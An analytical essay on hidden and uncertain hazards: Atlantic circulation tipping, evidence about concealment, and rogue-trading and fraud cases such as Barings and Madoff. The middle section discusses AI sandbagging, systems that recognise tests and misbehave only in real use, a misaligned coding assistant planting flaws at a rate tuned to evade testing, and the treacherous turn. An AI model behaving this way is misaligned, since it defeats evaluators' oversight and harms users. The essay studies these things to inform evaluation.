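Under fast warming, surface water in the northern Atlantic becomes lighter more quickly than the water below. The surface water can no longer sink deep enough to feed the southward flow, so the circulation weakens and brings less salt north. Fresh water then builds up in the top kilometre of the ocean, and the salt feedback completes the collapse.

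Slow warming gives the deep ocean time to become lighter at about the same pace as the surface, so water can keep sinking. Faster evaporation from the warmer water also helps, because it leaves salt behind. The retreat of sea ice helps too, because less ice drifts into the sinking region and melts there, and more of the sea is open to cold air. In the slow run, part of the Labrador Sea lost its ice after almost 800 years and began to mix deeply, which strengthened the circulation. Over centuries the extra salt spread through the deep Atlantic and flowed out to the south, a sign that the destabilising feedback was weakening.

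Van Westen and colleagues illustrate the result with a much simpler model that divides the Atlantic into five boxes. With 5°C of warming in the air over the northern Atlantic, its circulation collapses if the flow of fresh water into the ocean exceeds 0.342 sverdrups. (A sverdrup is a million cubic metres a second.) They set the inflow at 0.40, which is too much, but let it fall by 0.0325 for each degree that the northern ocean warms. Under slow warming the ocean eventually warms by 3.04°C, so the inflow becomes

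$$0.40 - 0.0325 \times 3.04 \approx 0.30,$$

and the circulation survives. When the air warms five times as fast, to the same final level, the ocean lags behind, the inflow does not fall soon enough, and the circulation collapses. If the inflow cannot fall at all, 5°C of warming is fatal at any speed. The box model can therefore tip by level or by rate, depending on how strongly warming reduces the supply of fresh water.

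The three main runs come from one climate model, and this version of it makes the Atlantic circulation unrealistically stable. To correct for that, van Westen and colleagues added 0.45 sverdrups of fresh water throughout, close to the 0.5 or so at which the circulation collapses without any warming. The circulation therefore began at about 13 sverdrups, compared with an observed 17. When they added only 0.18 sverdrups, it recovered under an intermediate emissions scenario that had made it collapse with 0.45. So the safe speed depends on how close the real circulation already is to collapse, which nobody knows.

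According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, the first version of the study compared the slow run with standard emissions scenarios, which differ in the amount and mix of pollutants as well as in speed. One reviewer objected that this did not isolate the effect of speed, and was satisfied after the team ran the two faster ramps. In the original comparison, the circulation began to collapse at 2.2°C in the middle scenario and at 2.8°C in the highest one, although the highest warms faster. Van Westen and colleagues attribute the gap to the different mixes of greenhouse gases and aerosols. They may be right, but then speed is only part of the explanation.

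The experiment is good evidence that the speed at which carbon dioxide rises can decide whether this circulation survives. It is much weaker evidence about which speeds are safe, because the team tested none between 0.5 and 2.5 ppm a year. Van Westen and colleagues give a critical warming rate of 0.29°C a decade, but they calculated it by assuming that collapse would begin at 2.5°C in 2060 and working out how fast the world would have to warm to reach that point, rather than by varying the rate in experiments. Jenny Mecking of Britain's National Oceanography Centre, who was not involved in the study, told Live Science that it could not on its own set limits on the rise in carbon dioxide (*The pace of climate change matters more than overall heat*).

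Other models give mixed results. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, subjected a range of models to extreme greenhouse-gas and freshwater forcing, and the circulation weakened without collapsing. But Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026), in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, describe simulations extended to 2300 in which the deep circulation vanished in every model under the highest emissions, and in at least one model under each lower scenario. Part of the conflict is over definitions, because Baker and colleagues count a collapse only if the flow falls to zero or reverses. In the extended simulations a weak, shallow circulation remained, but it carried no heat to the far north, so it would affect Europe in the same way as a complete shutdown.

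In those runs, deep mixing in the northern seas stopped within 20 to 30 years, and the deep circulation took about another 50 years to wind down. During those decades, measurements of the current itself could understate the danger.

For years, many researchers thought that climate models made the AMOC too stable. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks now ask whether the latest models make it too unstable, because direct observations show no significant decline and some of the models simulate too much warming from greenhouse gases. They do not claim that this is probably the case. Researchers are therefore unsure whether to adjust warnings based on the models up or down.

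### Looking for slower recovery

If models cannot locate a threshold, the system's behaviour might show that one is near. In the fold model, a small disturbance at $a = 0$ mostly dies away in half a unit of time. At $a = 0.38$, just short of the threshold, it takes ten times as long. This is called *critical slowing down*. The weather constantly disturbs the Atlantic, so researchers can look for slowing there without disturbing it themselves. As recovery slows, the effects of successive disturbances accumulate. The system's fluctuations become larger, and each value becomes more like the one before. Between $a = 0$ and $a = 0.38$, the variance increases about tenfold, and the correlation between values one unit of time apart rises from 0.14 to 0.83.

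The method has gaps. A large shock can tip the system at $a = 0.3$, when recovery has barely slowed. Fluctuations can also grow because the weather has become more variable, even with no threshold nearby. The method also needs a long record, but instruments have measured the AMOC directly only since 2004. For earlier decades, researchers rely on "fingerprints", patterns elsewhere that they expect to track the current. The most common is the temperature of a patch of ocean south of Greenland compared with the global average. That patch has cooled while most of the ocean has warmed, as a weaker northward flow of heat would cause.

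Critical slowing down does appear in this index. Boers and colleagues (*PLOS Climate*, October 2026) asked whether something other than the AMOC could be causing it. They examined simulations of 1850 to 2014 from 27 climate models. The team's conference poster, *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation* (Ben-Yami, Blaschke and colleagues, 2026), reports 133 runs; its title refers to the simulations. None of the models reproduced the slowing seen in the real index, and in most of them the simulated AMOC was not losing stability either. The team concluded that the signal in the real ocean probably comes from the AMOC, which may be losing stability. If ordinary processes unrelated to the AMOC could produce the signal, some model should have shown it.

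That reasoning works only if the models represent those other processes well, and there is reason to doubt that they do in this part of the ocean. Emirzade, Ajagun-Brauns and colleagues (2026), several of whom, including Boers, also worked on the *PLOS Climate* paper, studied five models in *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre*. Three did not produce the cool patch at all, and the other two misplaced it. They also found that, in the models, the traditional index was a poor guide to how quickly the AMOC recovered from disturbances, partly because it mixes the AMOC with the subpolar gyre, a separate rotating current. They trained new fingerprints to tell the two apart. Applied to real sea temperatures, these did not confirm the large recent weakening that the traditional index suggests, but they did not rule out a loss of stability.

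In June 2026, 61 experts from 11 countries met to discuss the AMOC. MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*, report broad agreement that statistical early-warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world. The participants worried about false positives, and thought that the statistics revealed too little without a better physical understanding of the current. The *PLOS Climate* study does not overturn that conclusion, because it tries to rule out one kind of false positive using models whose reliability is part of the dispute, and it does not estimate how close a threshold might be. Even researchers who take the signals seriously have cautioned against using them to predict when tipping would occur. Three people who worked on the *PLOS Climate* study also co-wrote *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of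 major Earth system components* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2023).

The workshop participants disagreed most about whether the circulation has already weakened. In *The AMOC is weakening* (2026), Stefan Rahmstorf and Levke Caesar of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research argue that it has. They accept that two decades of direct measurement are too few to separate climate change from natural variation, and that each longer reconstruction has limitations, but they conclude that several lines of evidence together strongly support a slowdown caused by global warming. The participants agreed that warming will weaken the AMOC in future, but were divided over whether the cool patch is a reliable sign that the weakening has begun. McCarthy and Caesar showed in *Can we trust projections of AMOC weakening based on climate models* (2023) that models often disagree with observation-based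 records even about whether the current strengthened or weakened over a given period, so models do not settle the question.

Even if Rahmstorf and Caesar are right, the threshold could still be far away. A current can weaken steadily without becoming less stable, and in the fold model the resting state drifts by only about 0.4 before the jump. A measured decline would be concerning, but it would not show how much further the current could safely weaken.

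### A measured stock and an unknown distance

Scientists know the concentration of carbon dioxide to about one part in a thousand and can follow the rise in temperature year by year. Warming stood at about 1.35°C in late 2025 and was increasing by 0.27°C a decade. If the threshold for the AMOC is a level of warming within the assessed range of 1.4 to 8°C, warming at that pace would reach it between two and nearly 250 years later. Measuring carbon dioxide ten times more precisely would hardly change either number, because almost all the uncertainty is about the ocean's response.

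If speed matters as much as van Westen and colleagues' experiment suggests, there is no single distance to the threshold. Warming of 2°C could be safe or disastrous depending on how quickly it happened. Nobody has hidden the relevant facts about the Atlantic. Researchers share their data and publish their disagreements, but they still cannot say whether the threshold is centuries away or has already been crossed.

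## What changes when the source of a hazard can hide it

Forecasts of terrorist attacks can change what terrorists do, whereas forecasts of the Atlantic circulation have no effect on it. Brown and Cox give an example in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), in which experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who understands the ranking avoids the top two, because the defenders may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they would probably fail. The attacker therefore chooses the third, and the two attacks ranked most likely have no chance of happening.

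This also affects how defenders should spend their money. *Nature plays with dice* compares ways of dividing a limited budget among several sites. The best policy against a chance hazard is to concentrate the money on the sites where it does the most good, while the best policy against an adversary is to spread it so as to limit the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

Brown and Cox's attacker has information about the defenders and predicts what they will do. To hide the danger as well, the attacker would have to change what the defenders see. An adversarial agent that conceals a danger must therefore be able to represent its observers, predict their response, and act to change what they see. The driver who brakes for a speed camera can do all three. The driver knows where the camera is, expects a fine, and slows down so that the camera records a legal speed.

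### Capability, intention and quantity

An agent can hide what it is able to do, what it intends to do, or how much of something it has built up.

Hiding a capability, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*, means deliberately performing worse than one could, as a pool hustler does by losing the first few games. The hustler's misses are poor evidence that he lacks skill, but making a difficult shot is still good evidence that he has it. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues likewise argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) that if an AI system knows it is being tested, its results can show the least it is capable of, but not the most.

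An agent hides an intention by behaving, while observed, as if it had different aims. A bookkeeper who plans to embezzle but keeps honest books for the first year looks just like an honest bookkeeper during that year. This kind of concealment can be the hardest to detect, because there may be nothing to measure outside the agent until it acts on the intention.

An accumulated quantity, such as a trader's losses or a weapons programme's fissile material, is easier to check because an inspector with independent records of what has gone in and out can calculate how much there should be. To hide a discrepancy, the agent must falsify at least one of those records or keep something from being recorded.

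### Bacteria, cars and bluffs

Some sources of hazard have only part of what the definition requires.

| Source | Represents observers | Predicts their response | Changes what they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria becoming resistant to a drug | No | No | No |
| Malaria parasites losing the gene that a test relies on | No | No | Yes |
| Volkswagen's emissions software | Only recognises the test | No | Yes |
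| The engineers behind the software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A state bluffing about its weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, but exaggerates the danger |

Bacteria evolve resistance to a drug without any information about the doctor. Stein, Salvioli and colleagues (2023), in *Stackelberg evolutionary game theory*, model such cases as a game between a rational leader, such as a doctor or a fishery manager, and followers that evolve. The leader can anticipate and steer the followers' evolution, but the followers can adapt only to what the leader has already done, so bacteria cannot hold back their resistance until the doctor has run out of other drugs. Doctors can waste this advantage by treating constantly and aggressively, which Stein and colleagues find is often the worst strategy.

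Evolution can still defeat a test. Most rapid tests for falciparum malaria in Africa detect a particular protein, and they miss parasites that have lost the genes for that protein and a closely related one. *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* draws on a survey of 12,572 people near the country's borders, and estimates that the tests would miss 9.7% of cases. The proposed explanation is that people who test positive get treated, so testing favours the parasites it fails to detect. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* found such parasites in the country before the tests were in wide use, so testing did not create them. A laboratory test for antibiotic resistance is harder to escape in this way, because it checks whether the bacteria grow in the presence of the drug, which is what makes them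 dangerous.

Simulated evolution can produce something even closer to deceit. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution (2018)* describes an experiment by a researcher named Ofria on computer programs that copied themselves and mutated. To stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, Ofria had the system test each mutant in a separate environment and delete any that outpaced its parent. The programs eventually sped up anyway, because they had evolved to recognise the test environment by its unchanging inputs and to stop copying themselves there. When Ofria gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, the programs evolved to use their speed-enhancing tricks only some of the time, at random, so some of them still passed the test. Ofria finally succeeded by measuring copying speed in the normal environment and removing the fast programs there.

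None of these programs had any representation of Ofria. Kovařík and colleagues argue that this should not matter to evaluators, because a test fails just as badly when a system merely behaves as if it were reasoning strategically. They are right about tests already in use, but the distinction matters when evaluators introduce a new one. An evolving population can adapt to the new test only after being exposed to it, while an agent that predicts its observers may be ready for it in advance.

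Volkswagen's engineers used a simple device to hide how much its diesel cars polluted. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017), they realised in 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet new American limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers. They wrote software that recognised the official laboratory test, in which a car on rollers follows a published sequence of speeds. The emissions controls worked properly during the test, but on the road the software cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Under American law, such software is a *defeat device*. In May 2006 one engineer cautioned colleagues by email against using the software as it stood because it was "pure" cycle-beating, according to the plea agreement published by the department.

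The software could detect a test, but it had no representation of a regulator or of the consequences of a bad result. The engineers understood both, so they were the adversarial agent and the software was their tool. After researchers reported in 2014 that the cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, employees spent over 18 months giving regulators innocent-sounding technical explanations, which the software could not have done.

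A state that hints at weapons it doesn't have meets all three parts of the definition, but its bluff is not concealment in the sense used here, because it hides weakness and so makes the danger look larger. Bluffing does make concealment harder to correct for, because an observer who knows only that a state is manipulating the evidence can't tell whether to raise or lower their estimate of the danger.

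### What a clean test is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous. Each test exposes a dangerous system 30% of the time, and a safe system always passes. If $c$ is the chance that a dangerous system passes one test, then after $n$ clean tests Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{dangerous}) = \frac{0.1\,c^n}{0.1\,c^n + 0.9}.$$

With $c = 0.7$, a dangerous system has only a 2.8% chance of passing ten tests, so ten clean results cut the probability of danger from 10% to about 0.3%.

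Suppose that a dangerous system recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in them. It can be caught only in the remaining 5%, so each test catches it with probability $0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.015$, and $c$ rises to 0.985. A dangerous system now has an 86% chance of passing all ten tests, and the probability of danger falls only to about 8.7%. It would take 236 clean tests to provide as much reassurance as ten did before.

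Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes that each test has an independent chance of fooling the system, but tests written by the same team may share a giveaway.

| How a dangerous system behaves | Probability of danger after 10 clean tests | After 236 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises no tests | 0.3% | almost zero |
| Recognises each test with 95% probability, independently | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Has a 95% chance of recognising the whole set, otherwise none | 9.6% | 9.5% |
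| Misbehaves only when certain that it is not in a test | 10% | 10% |

The last row is based on an argument by Kovařík and colleagues. They consider an AI system that sometimes sees an unmistakable sign that it is in real use, such as something no tester could have staged. If such signs are common enough, its best strategy may be to behave well until it sees one. Testers could then run a million tests without learning how it would behave in real use. If the system can often recognise tests but can never be sure it is in real use, it can only misbehave in situations that might be tests, so testers can catch it. Evaluators therefore have to prevent the system from recognising real use, as well as make tests harder to recognise.

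### Inspection and deterrence

Inspectors want to prevent violations as well as find them. Game theorists study this problem with the *inspection game*, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who would profit from breaking a rule. Suppose that a violation brings a gain $G$ if it goes undetected and a penalty $P$ if it doesn't, and that complying brings nothing. If the probability of detection is $q$, the violator can expect

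$$(1-q)\,G - q\,P.$$

This is negative, so that violating is worse than complying, when

$$q > \frac{G}{G+P}.$$

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent condition for states that have signed an arms-control treaty. With a gain of £100 and a penalty of £900, the threshold is 10%. If inspections always detect violations, randomly inspecting slightly more than one case in ten is enough to deter them.

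The threshold depends on the rules of the game. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game (2025)*, violators keep their gain even when caught, so the threshold is $G/P$, or 11% in this example. *Inspection and crime prevention (2013)* allows for inspections that miss some violations. If an inspection catches a violator only 30% of the time, inspectors have to check one case in three to reach a detection rate of 10%. If it catches them only 5% of the time, checking every case is not enough. An agent that recognises inspections can lower this catch rate.

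If everyone complies, inspectors have no reason to pay for inspections, but once they stop inspecting, breaking the rules becomes worthwhile again. In equilibrium, both sides therefore act at random and some violations continue. Each side's rate then depends only on the other side's incentives, so a heavier penalty leads to fewer inspections and leaves the rate of violations unchanged. Inspectors can do better by committing in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games (2014)* considers an inspector with a fixed number of visits, which the other side can count. If the inspector is committed to a random schedule, the other side obeys the law as long as any visits remain.

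Avenhaus applies the theory to Munich's public transport. Under the model, inspectors should check a passenger's ticket with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the city's figures roughly fitted this rule. The fines should then have paid for the inspectors, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that they covered only about half the cost. According to Avenhaus, one reason is that habitual fare dodgers often recognise the inspectors before they can start checking.

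Deterrence fails completely if the agent expects to escape all penalty. With $P = 0$ the threshold is $G/G = 1$, so even a 99% chance of detection leaves violating more attractive than complying. Some agents expect no penalty because their opponents have no effective way to punish them. Keohane and Zeckhauser argue in *Ecology of Terror Defense* that threats of retaliation, which restrained both sides in the Cold War, can no longer be the main way of containing enemies who are terrorists. Other agents expect detection to come too late. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models agreements that achieve their purpose only if inspectors detect a violation within a critical time. Someone plotting a coup does not fear punishment after a success, because the plotters would then control the courts. The misaligned AI in Nick Bostrom's *treacherous turn* is in a similar position, since it cooperates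 while weak and defects once it can succeed. Inspection can still deter such an agent while an attempt would probably fail, because a failed attempt can be punished, but this protection weakens as the agent's chance of success grows.

### The costs of hiding

Concealment is difficult and imperfect, which is a good reason not to dismiss every test that finds no problem. A concealer has to behave consistently, and Volkswagen's software did not. Around 2012, parts began to fail in some of the cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were running in test mode on the road, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test. They also had it monitor the steering wheel's angle, which made tests easier to recognise. The company then had to mislead regulators and customers about the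 update's purpose.

Hiding also means giving up gains. Kovařík and colleagues imagine an AI coding assistant that undergoes 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, performs 10,000 real tasks. A misaligned version wants to plant security flaws in the real tasks but cannot tell them from tests. If it plants a flaw with probability $p$ each time, it does best by maximising

$$(1-p)^{1000} \times p,$$

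which gives $p = 1/1001$. Testers then catch it about 63% of the time, and if it gets through, it plants only about ten flaws in 10,000 tasks. Testing thus restrains even a misaligned system that it fails to expose. But Kovařík and colleagues warn against concluding that enough tests could reduce the harm to almost nothing, since a real system might sometimes know that it was in use, or might do harm in ways that testers could not recognise. And if a single flaw could cause a disaster, ten would be far too many.

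Difficulties like these grow with time and with the number of people involved, so they hinder a concealer that must keep up the deception for years much more than one that needs to hide only briefly before a single decisive act. Even over long periods, they may not be enough. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of the cars in the United States, beginning with the 2009 model year, before regulators exposed the software.

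### Observations that stay informative

Researchers found the discrepancy in Volkswagen's emissions by measuring them on the road, where there was no laboratory test for the software to recognise. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on Californian roads. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, though both had met the limit in the official laboratory test. The third car generally met the limit on the road too, except on hilly rural routes, so road driving alone could not explain the other two results. Thompson and colleagues cautioned against generalising from three cars. They had found a difference between road and laboratory results that the software's makers then had to explain, though they had not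 discovered the software itself. The later settlement required Volkswagen to run road tests with the same type of equipment.

The software could change what came out of the exhaust pipe, but not how the instrument measured it. Such physical traces remain informative if the agent cannot control them, as do independent records of what enters and leaves a hidden stock. A system's successes still show what it can do. Bad results also keep most of their value as evidence, because an agent trying to look safe has no reason to fake them. However, a safe system can make mistakes, and a bluffing agent may want to look dangerous.

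Investigators can also examine the mechanism itself, by reading a car's software or by using interpretability on an AI system. Interpretability is the attempt to work out from a model's internal activity what it is doing and why. Kovařík and colleagues think interpretability may be harder to fool than a standard test, but they warn that advanced systems might learn to fool it too.

Road testing exposed Volkswagen only after the cars were in use. The tests were still worthwhile because each car did a little harm with every kilometre, and regulators could prevent the rest of it. Observing real use helps far less when the first real violation is the catastrophe. Evaluators then have to rely on tests that the agent cannot tell from real use, on examining how the agent works, or on traces it leaves while preparing.

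## Hidden exposure in finance: accumulation with concealment

Hiding a growing loss takes money, and the person hiding it usually has to get that money from someone else. A trader can falsify his own bank's books, but a futures exchange keeps separate books and requires payment in cash. Nick Leeson, who ran the Singapore futures business of the British merchant bank Barings, hid losses from his employer for two and a half years. For roughly the last year of that period, Barings unknowingly sent him the cash he needed to keep going.

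### Account 88888

Barings allowed Leeson to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, mainly in futures on Japanese government bonds and on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares. A futures contract is a commitment to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Whenever he bought on one exchange, he was supposed to sell the same amount on the other, so that a general rise or fall in the market would make no difference to the bank. Instead he bet on the market's direction and put the bets in account 88888. He had opened the account in July 1992, officially to hold trades that staff could not immediately reconcile, and got a consultant to remove it from the daily reports to London.

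Leeson also ran the back office, which records and settles trades. He would trade between 88888 and one of the official accounts at the market price, then tell the clerks to enter a different price in the books. On 23 January 1995, for example, he traded 3,000 contracts at 17,810 and had them recorded at 18,815. That moved ¥1.5 billion of apparent profit into the official account and an equal loss into 88888. According to Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand* (2003), a summary of a High Court judgment, false entries at most month-ends brought the balance of 88888 to zero, and reversing entries restored it the next day.

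The Board of Banking Supervision published the official inquiry's findings in its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). *Not Just One Man*, a case study of the collapse, reproduces the inquiry's figures for what Leeson reported and what actually happened.

| Period | Reported profit | Actual loss | Hidden loss at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8m | £21m | £23m |
| 1994 | £28.5m | £185m | £208m |
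| 1 January to 27 February 1995 | £18.6m | £619m | £827m |

Closing the remaining positions brought the total loss to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Barings had about £350 million in capital. Administrators took over on 26 February, and the Dutch group ING later bought the bank for £1.

### Why the losses accelerated

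Leeson lost an average of £58,000 a day in 1993, £507,000 a day in 1994 and £10.7 million a day in the last 58 days. A hidden loss gives a trader a reason to bet more, because only a large win can remove it before someone discovers it, whereas carbon dioxide in the air gives nobody a reason to emit more.

Suppose a trader has hidden a loss of £2 million, about what Leeson had lost by the end of 1992, and makes a bet with an even chance of winning it back. If the bet succeeds, there is nothing left to hide. If it fails, the loss is £4 million and the next bet has to be twice as big. After $n$ failures in a row the hidden loss, in millions of pounds, is

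$$L_n = 2 \times 2^n.$$

Nine failures would make the loss £1,024 million. Only one trader in 512 would be that unlucky, and the other 511 would get back to zero, perhaps without anyone finding out. The average loss per trader would still be £2 million, but one employer would bear the entire loss. Famous rogue traders may therefore be a poor guide to how hidden losses usually end.

Leeson's losses grew less neatly than this. They fell to a low point in May 1994, and in early February 1995 he briefly won back everything he had lost since the start of the year. Most of the final loss came in the last two weeks, and a quarter of the eventual total came on a single day. But his bets kept growing. Account 88888 had no net position in Nikkei futures when an earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January 1995. Three days later Leeson bought 10,814 contracts. By 27 January he held 27,158, and by 22 February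 60,846. Each contract lost ¥500 for every point the index fell, so a drop of 1,000 points, like the one on 23 January, would have cost ¥5.4 billion on the first of these positions and ¥30.4 billion on the last.

The concealment added to the danger. Someone who sells an option receives a premium immediately, and pays out later if the market moves far enough. Leeson used premiums to offset the losses in account 88888 at several reporting dates, including the end of 1993, so hiding those losses exposed the bank to further ones. He sold 34,400 options in November and December 1994 alone. They would make money if the Nikkei stayed near 19,000 or 20,000, but it fell below 18,000 after the earthquake.

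The inquiry could not ask Leeson why he then bought so many futures, because he declined to co-operate. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that the board could not determine Leeson's motives (Hansard, 1995). Leeson may have thought the market had overreacted, or he may have hoped to hold up the index and protect his options.

### The money from London

A futures exchange makes each trader deposit *margin*, money that covers possible losses, and demands more cash every day that a position loses value. Leeson could make account 88888 show a balance of zero in Barings' books, but the Singapore exchange, SIMEX, used its own records to calculate how much was owed on it.

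At first he could pay without asking London, because SIMEX required his company to collect more margin from customers than it had to pass on, and he used the surplus. By early 1994 the surplus was too small, so he began asking London for dollars that were not linked to any particular customer. Funding from London and Tokyo reached $354 million by the end of that year. In the next two months it rose by $835 million, to about twice the group's capital.

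Leeson tried to weaken this trace too. The Independent quoted a description of how he set the positions in account 88888 against those of a Japanese client, which reduced the margin the accounting system calculated. He also told staff to shred the office copies of the account's statements.

Even so, London had plenty of evidence that something was wrong. Leeson's requests for cash were usually for round sums, split equally between clients' trades and the bank's own, which could hardly have happened by chance. The group treasurer noticed and attributed this to sloppy bookkeeping. Managers believed they were lending clients more than £300 million against collateral of about £31 million, but the credit committee never formally reviewed the loans. A standard margin program could have shown London that Leeson was asking for far more cash than his reported positions required. Singapore's investigators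 found that Baring Securities had received details of the margin calls every day, according to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*.

Direct warnings failed as well. In August 1994 the bank's internal auditors reported that Leeson had "an excessive concentration of powers" and recommended that he give up four duties, including supervision of the back office, but he kept all four. On 11 January 1995 SIMEX complained in writing of a shortfall of about $116 million in account 88888, which it identified by number. Simon Jones, the senior manager in Singapore who dealt with the letter, let Leeson draft the reply. Later that month the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, asked about the size of Barings' positions. Managers were not worried, because they thought every position was offset by an opposite one on another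 exchange.

Barings could have acted while the loss was still affordable. In 2003 the High Court held that by the end of April 1994, ten months before the collapse, the dollar funding had gone on for so long that the bank should have investigated it. The Reserve Bank of Australia thinks that even the £208 million hidden at the end of 1994 might not have brought the group down. *Not Just One Man* puts the point of no return at the end of January 1995, which seems too early, because Leeson recovered the year's losses a few days later. If Barings had found the positions then and managed to close them, it might have survived.

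### Madoff's invented trades

Bernard Madoff, a New York money manager, ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' deposits. He kept his clients' money in a bank account and sent them statements of trades that had never happened. The accumulated hazard he hid was the gap between what he owed them and what he had, rather than trading losses.

Such a gap can grow more slowly than a gambler's losses. Suppose clients think they have £100 million, the invented return is 10% a year, and they withdraw 10% of their stated balances each year. New deposits of £10 million cover the first year's withdrawals, but the invented return raises the stated balances by 10%, so each year's deposits have to be 10% larger than the last. The scheme needs £26 million a year after ten years and £67 million after twenty. A popular manager can raise such sums for a long time, provided clients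 don't all want their money at once. In the financial crisis of 2008, Madoff's clients asked for about $7 billion, and he confessed that December.

Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, had worked out years earlier that the returns could not be real. Madoff claimed to protect his clients' shares by trading options on a stock index, and Markopolos calculated that a fund of that size would need more of these options than existed. Madoff could not easily fake this check, because he could invent his own trades but not the size of the options market. Markopolos took his analysis to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2000 and sent it a longer version in 2005, but the SEC did not act on it. The Rational Walk's *SEC Madoff Failures* (2009) counts six complaints to the agency between June 1992 and the confession. Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*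 quotes the SEC's inspector general, who later concluded that the complaints gave the agency "more than ample information".

### Lehman's quarter-ends

Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that failed in September 2008, needed to look less indebted only on the dates when it reported its accounts. In a repo, an ordinary short-term loan, a bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later. Lehman used a version it called Repo 105, in which the securities were worth at least 5% more than the cash, and recorded it as a sale instead of a loan.

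Lehman then used the cash to pay off other debts. A firm with assets of £200 billion and capital of £10 billion, for example, has a leverage ratio of 20. If it "sells" £20 billion of assets in this way and repays debt with the proceeds, the ratio falls to 18, although the firm still has to buy the assets back. A few days into the new quarter it borrows the money to do so, and the ratio returns to 20.

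Lehman had used the technique since 2001, and relied on it much more from late 2007, when markets were pressing banks to cut their leverage. Financial Training Partners' *Lehman Brothers What's All the Fuss About* gives the amounts for three successive quarters as $38.6 billion, $49.1 billion and $50.4 billion. Lehman's auditors treated anything above about $1.8 billion as large enough to matter. Financial Training Partners thought the press had made too much of it, and that a credit analyst would have been less alarmed. But the effect mattered to Lehman, which risked a ratings downgrade if it could not reduce its leverage and would have lost heavily by selling assets outright.

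Some people inside the bank knew about it. HousingWire's *Examiner finds Repo 105 helped disguise Lehman's ailing health* quotes an April 2008 email in which Bart McDade, then head of equities, called Repo 105 "another drug we r on". The bank's financial controller had warned two successive finance chiefs that it could damage Lehman's reputation. Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, found that Lehman's reports were materially misleading about its finances. He concluded that there were grounds to sue, which is not a verdict, and left open whether the accounting technically complied with the relevant standard.

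### Archegos and First Brands

Archegos Capital Management, which invested the fortune of the trader Bill Hwang, collapsed in March 2021. It had bet on the shares of a few companies through *total return swaps*. In such a swap, a bank typically buys the shares and passes the gains and losses to its client in exchange for a fee. The bank therefore appears as the owner of the shares, and the client does not have to disclose them as its own.

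Archegos divided its swaps among several banks. If a fund has £5 billion of the same shares at each of six banks, each bank may think it could sell its £5 billion without much trouble if the fund failed to pay, but together the six would be trying to sell £30 billion at once. When the shares fell and Archegos could not meet its margin calls, the banks rushed to sell, and Credit Suisse alone lost about $5.5 billion. The banks had known they could not see the whole position and had asked Archegos about it. In 2024 a federal jury in New York convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation, after hearing that Archegos had lied to the banks about its holdings.

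First Brands, an American maker of car parts, filed for bankruptcy in September 2025 and said it was investigating whether it had raised money from more than one financier on the same customer invoices. That November its new management sued its founder, Patrick James, alleging fraud that included borrowing against false invoices. James denied wrongdoing. The lawsuit and the denial do not establish why First Brands could not pay its debts. If the allegation about the invoices is right, the case resembles Archegos, since each financier could check its own claim but not the others' claims.

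### When hiding needs no outside help

These cases suggest that hidden stocks become harder to hide as they grow, because keeping them hidden takes more and more help from outsiders.

| Case | What the concealer needed from others | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Barings | Cash for margin calls | Losses exceeded the bank's capital |
| Madoff | New deposits | Clients withdrew too much |
| Lehman | Partners to hold its securities at quarter-end | The bank failed for wider reasons |
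| Archegos | Credit from several banks | Share prices fell |

No inspector uncovered the hidden exposure in time to prevent any of these failures. That is partly because the cases that become well known tend to be those that were not caught early. A bank that finds a hidden loss of £5 million may quietly dismiss someone, so we cannot tell from famous collapses how often growing demands for cash lead to early discovery.

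Barings also shows that the claim has a lower limit. For about a year and a half, Leeson needed nothing from London because the surplus margin was enough. If $R$ is the loss that a concealer can cover alone, and $K$ is the loss that would destroy the institution, requests for money can give a useful warning only while the hidden loss $L$ satisfies

$$R < L < K.$$

At Barings this range was wide. The loss was £23 million shortly before Leeson asked London for help, and the bank's capital was about fifteen times that. If he had been able to cover £400 million himself, the bank would already have been insolvent when he first asked.

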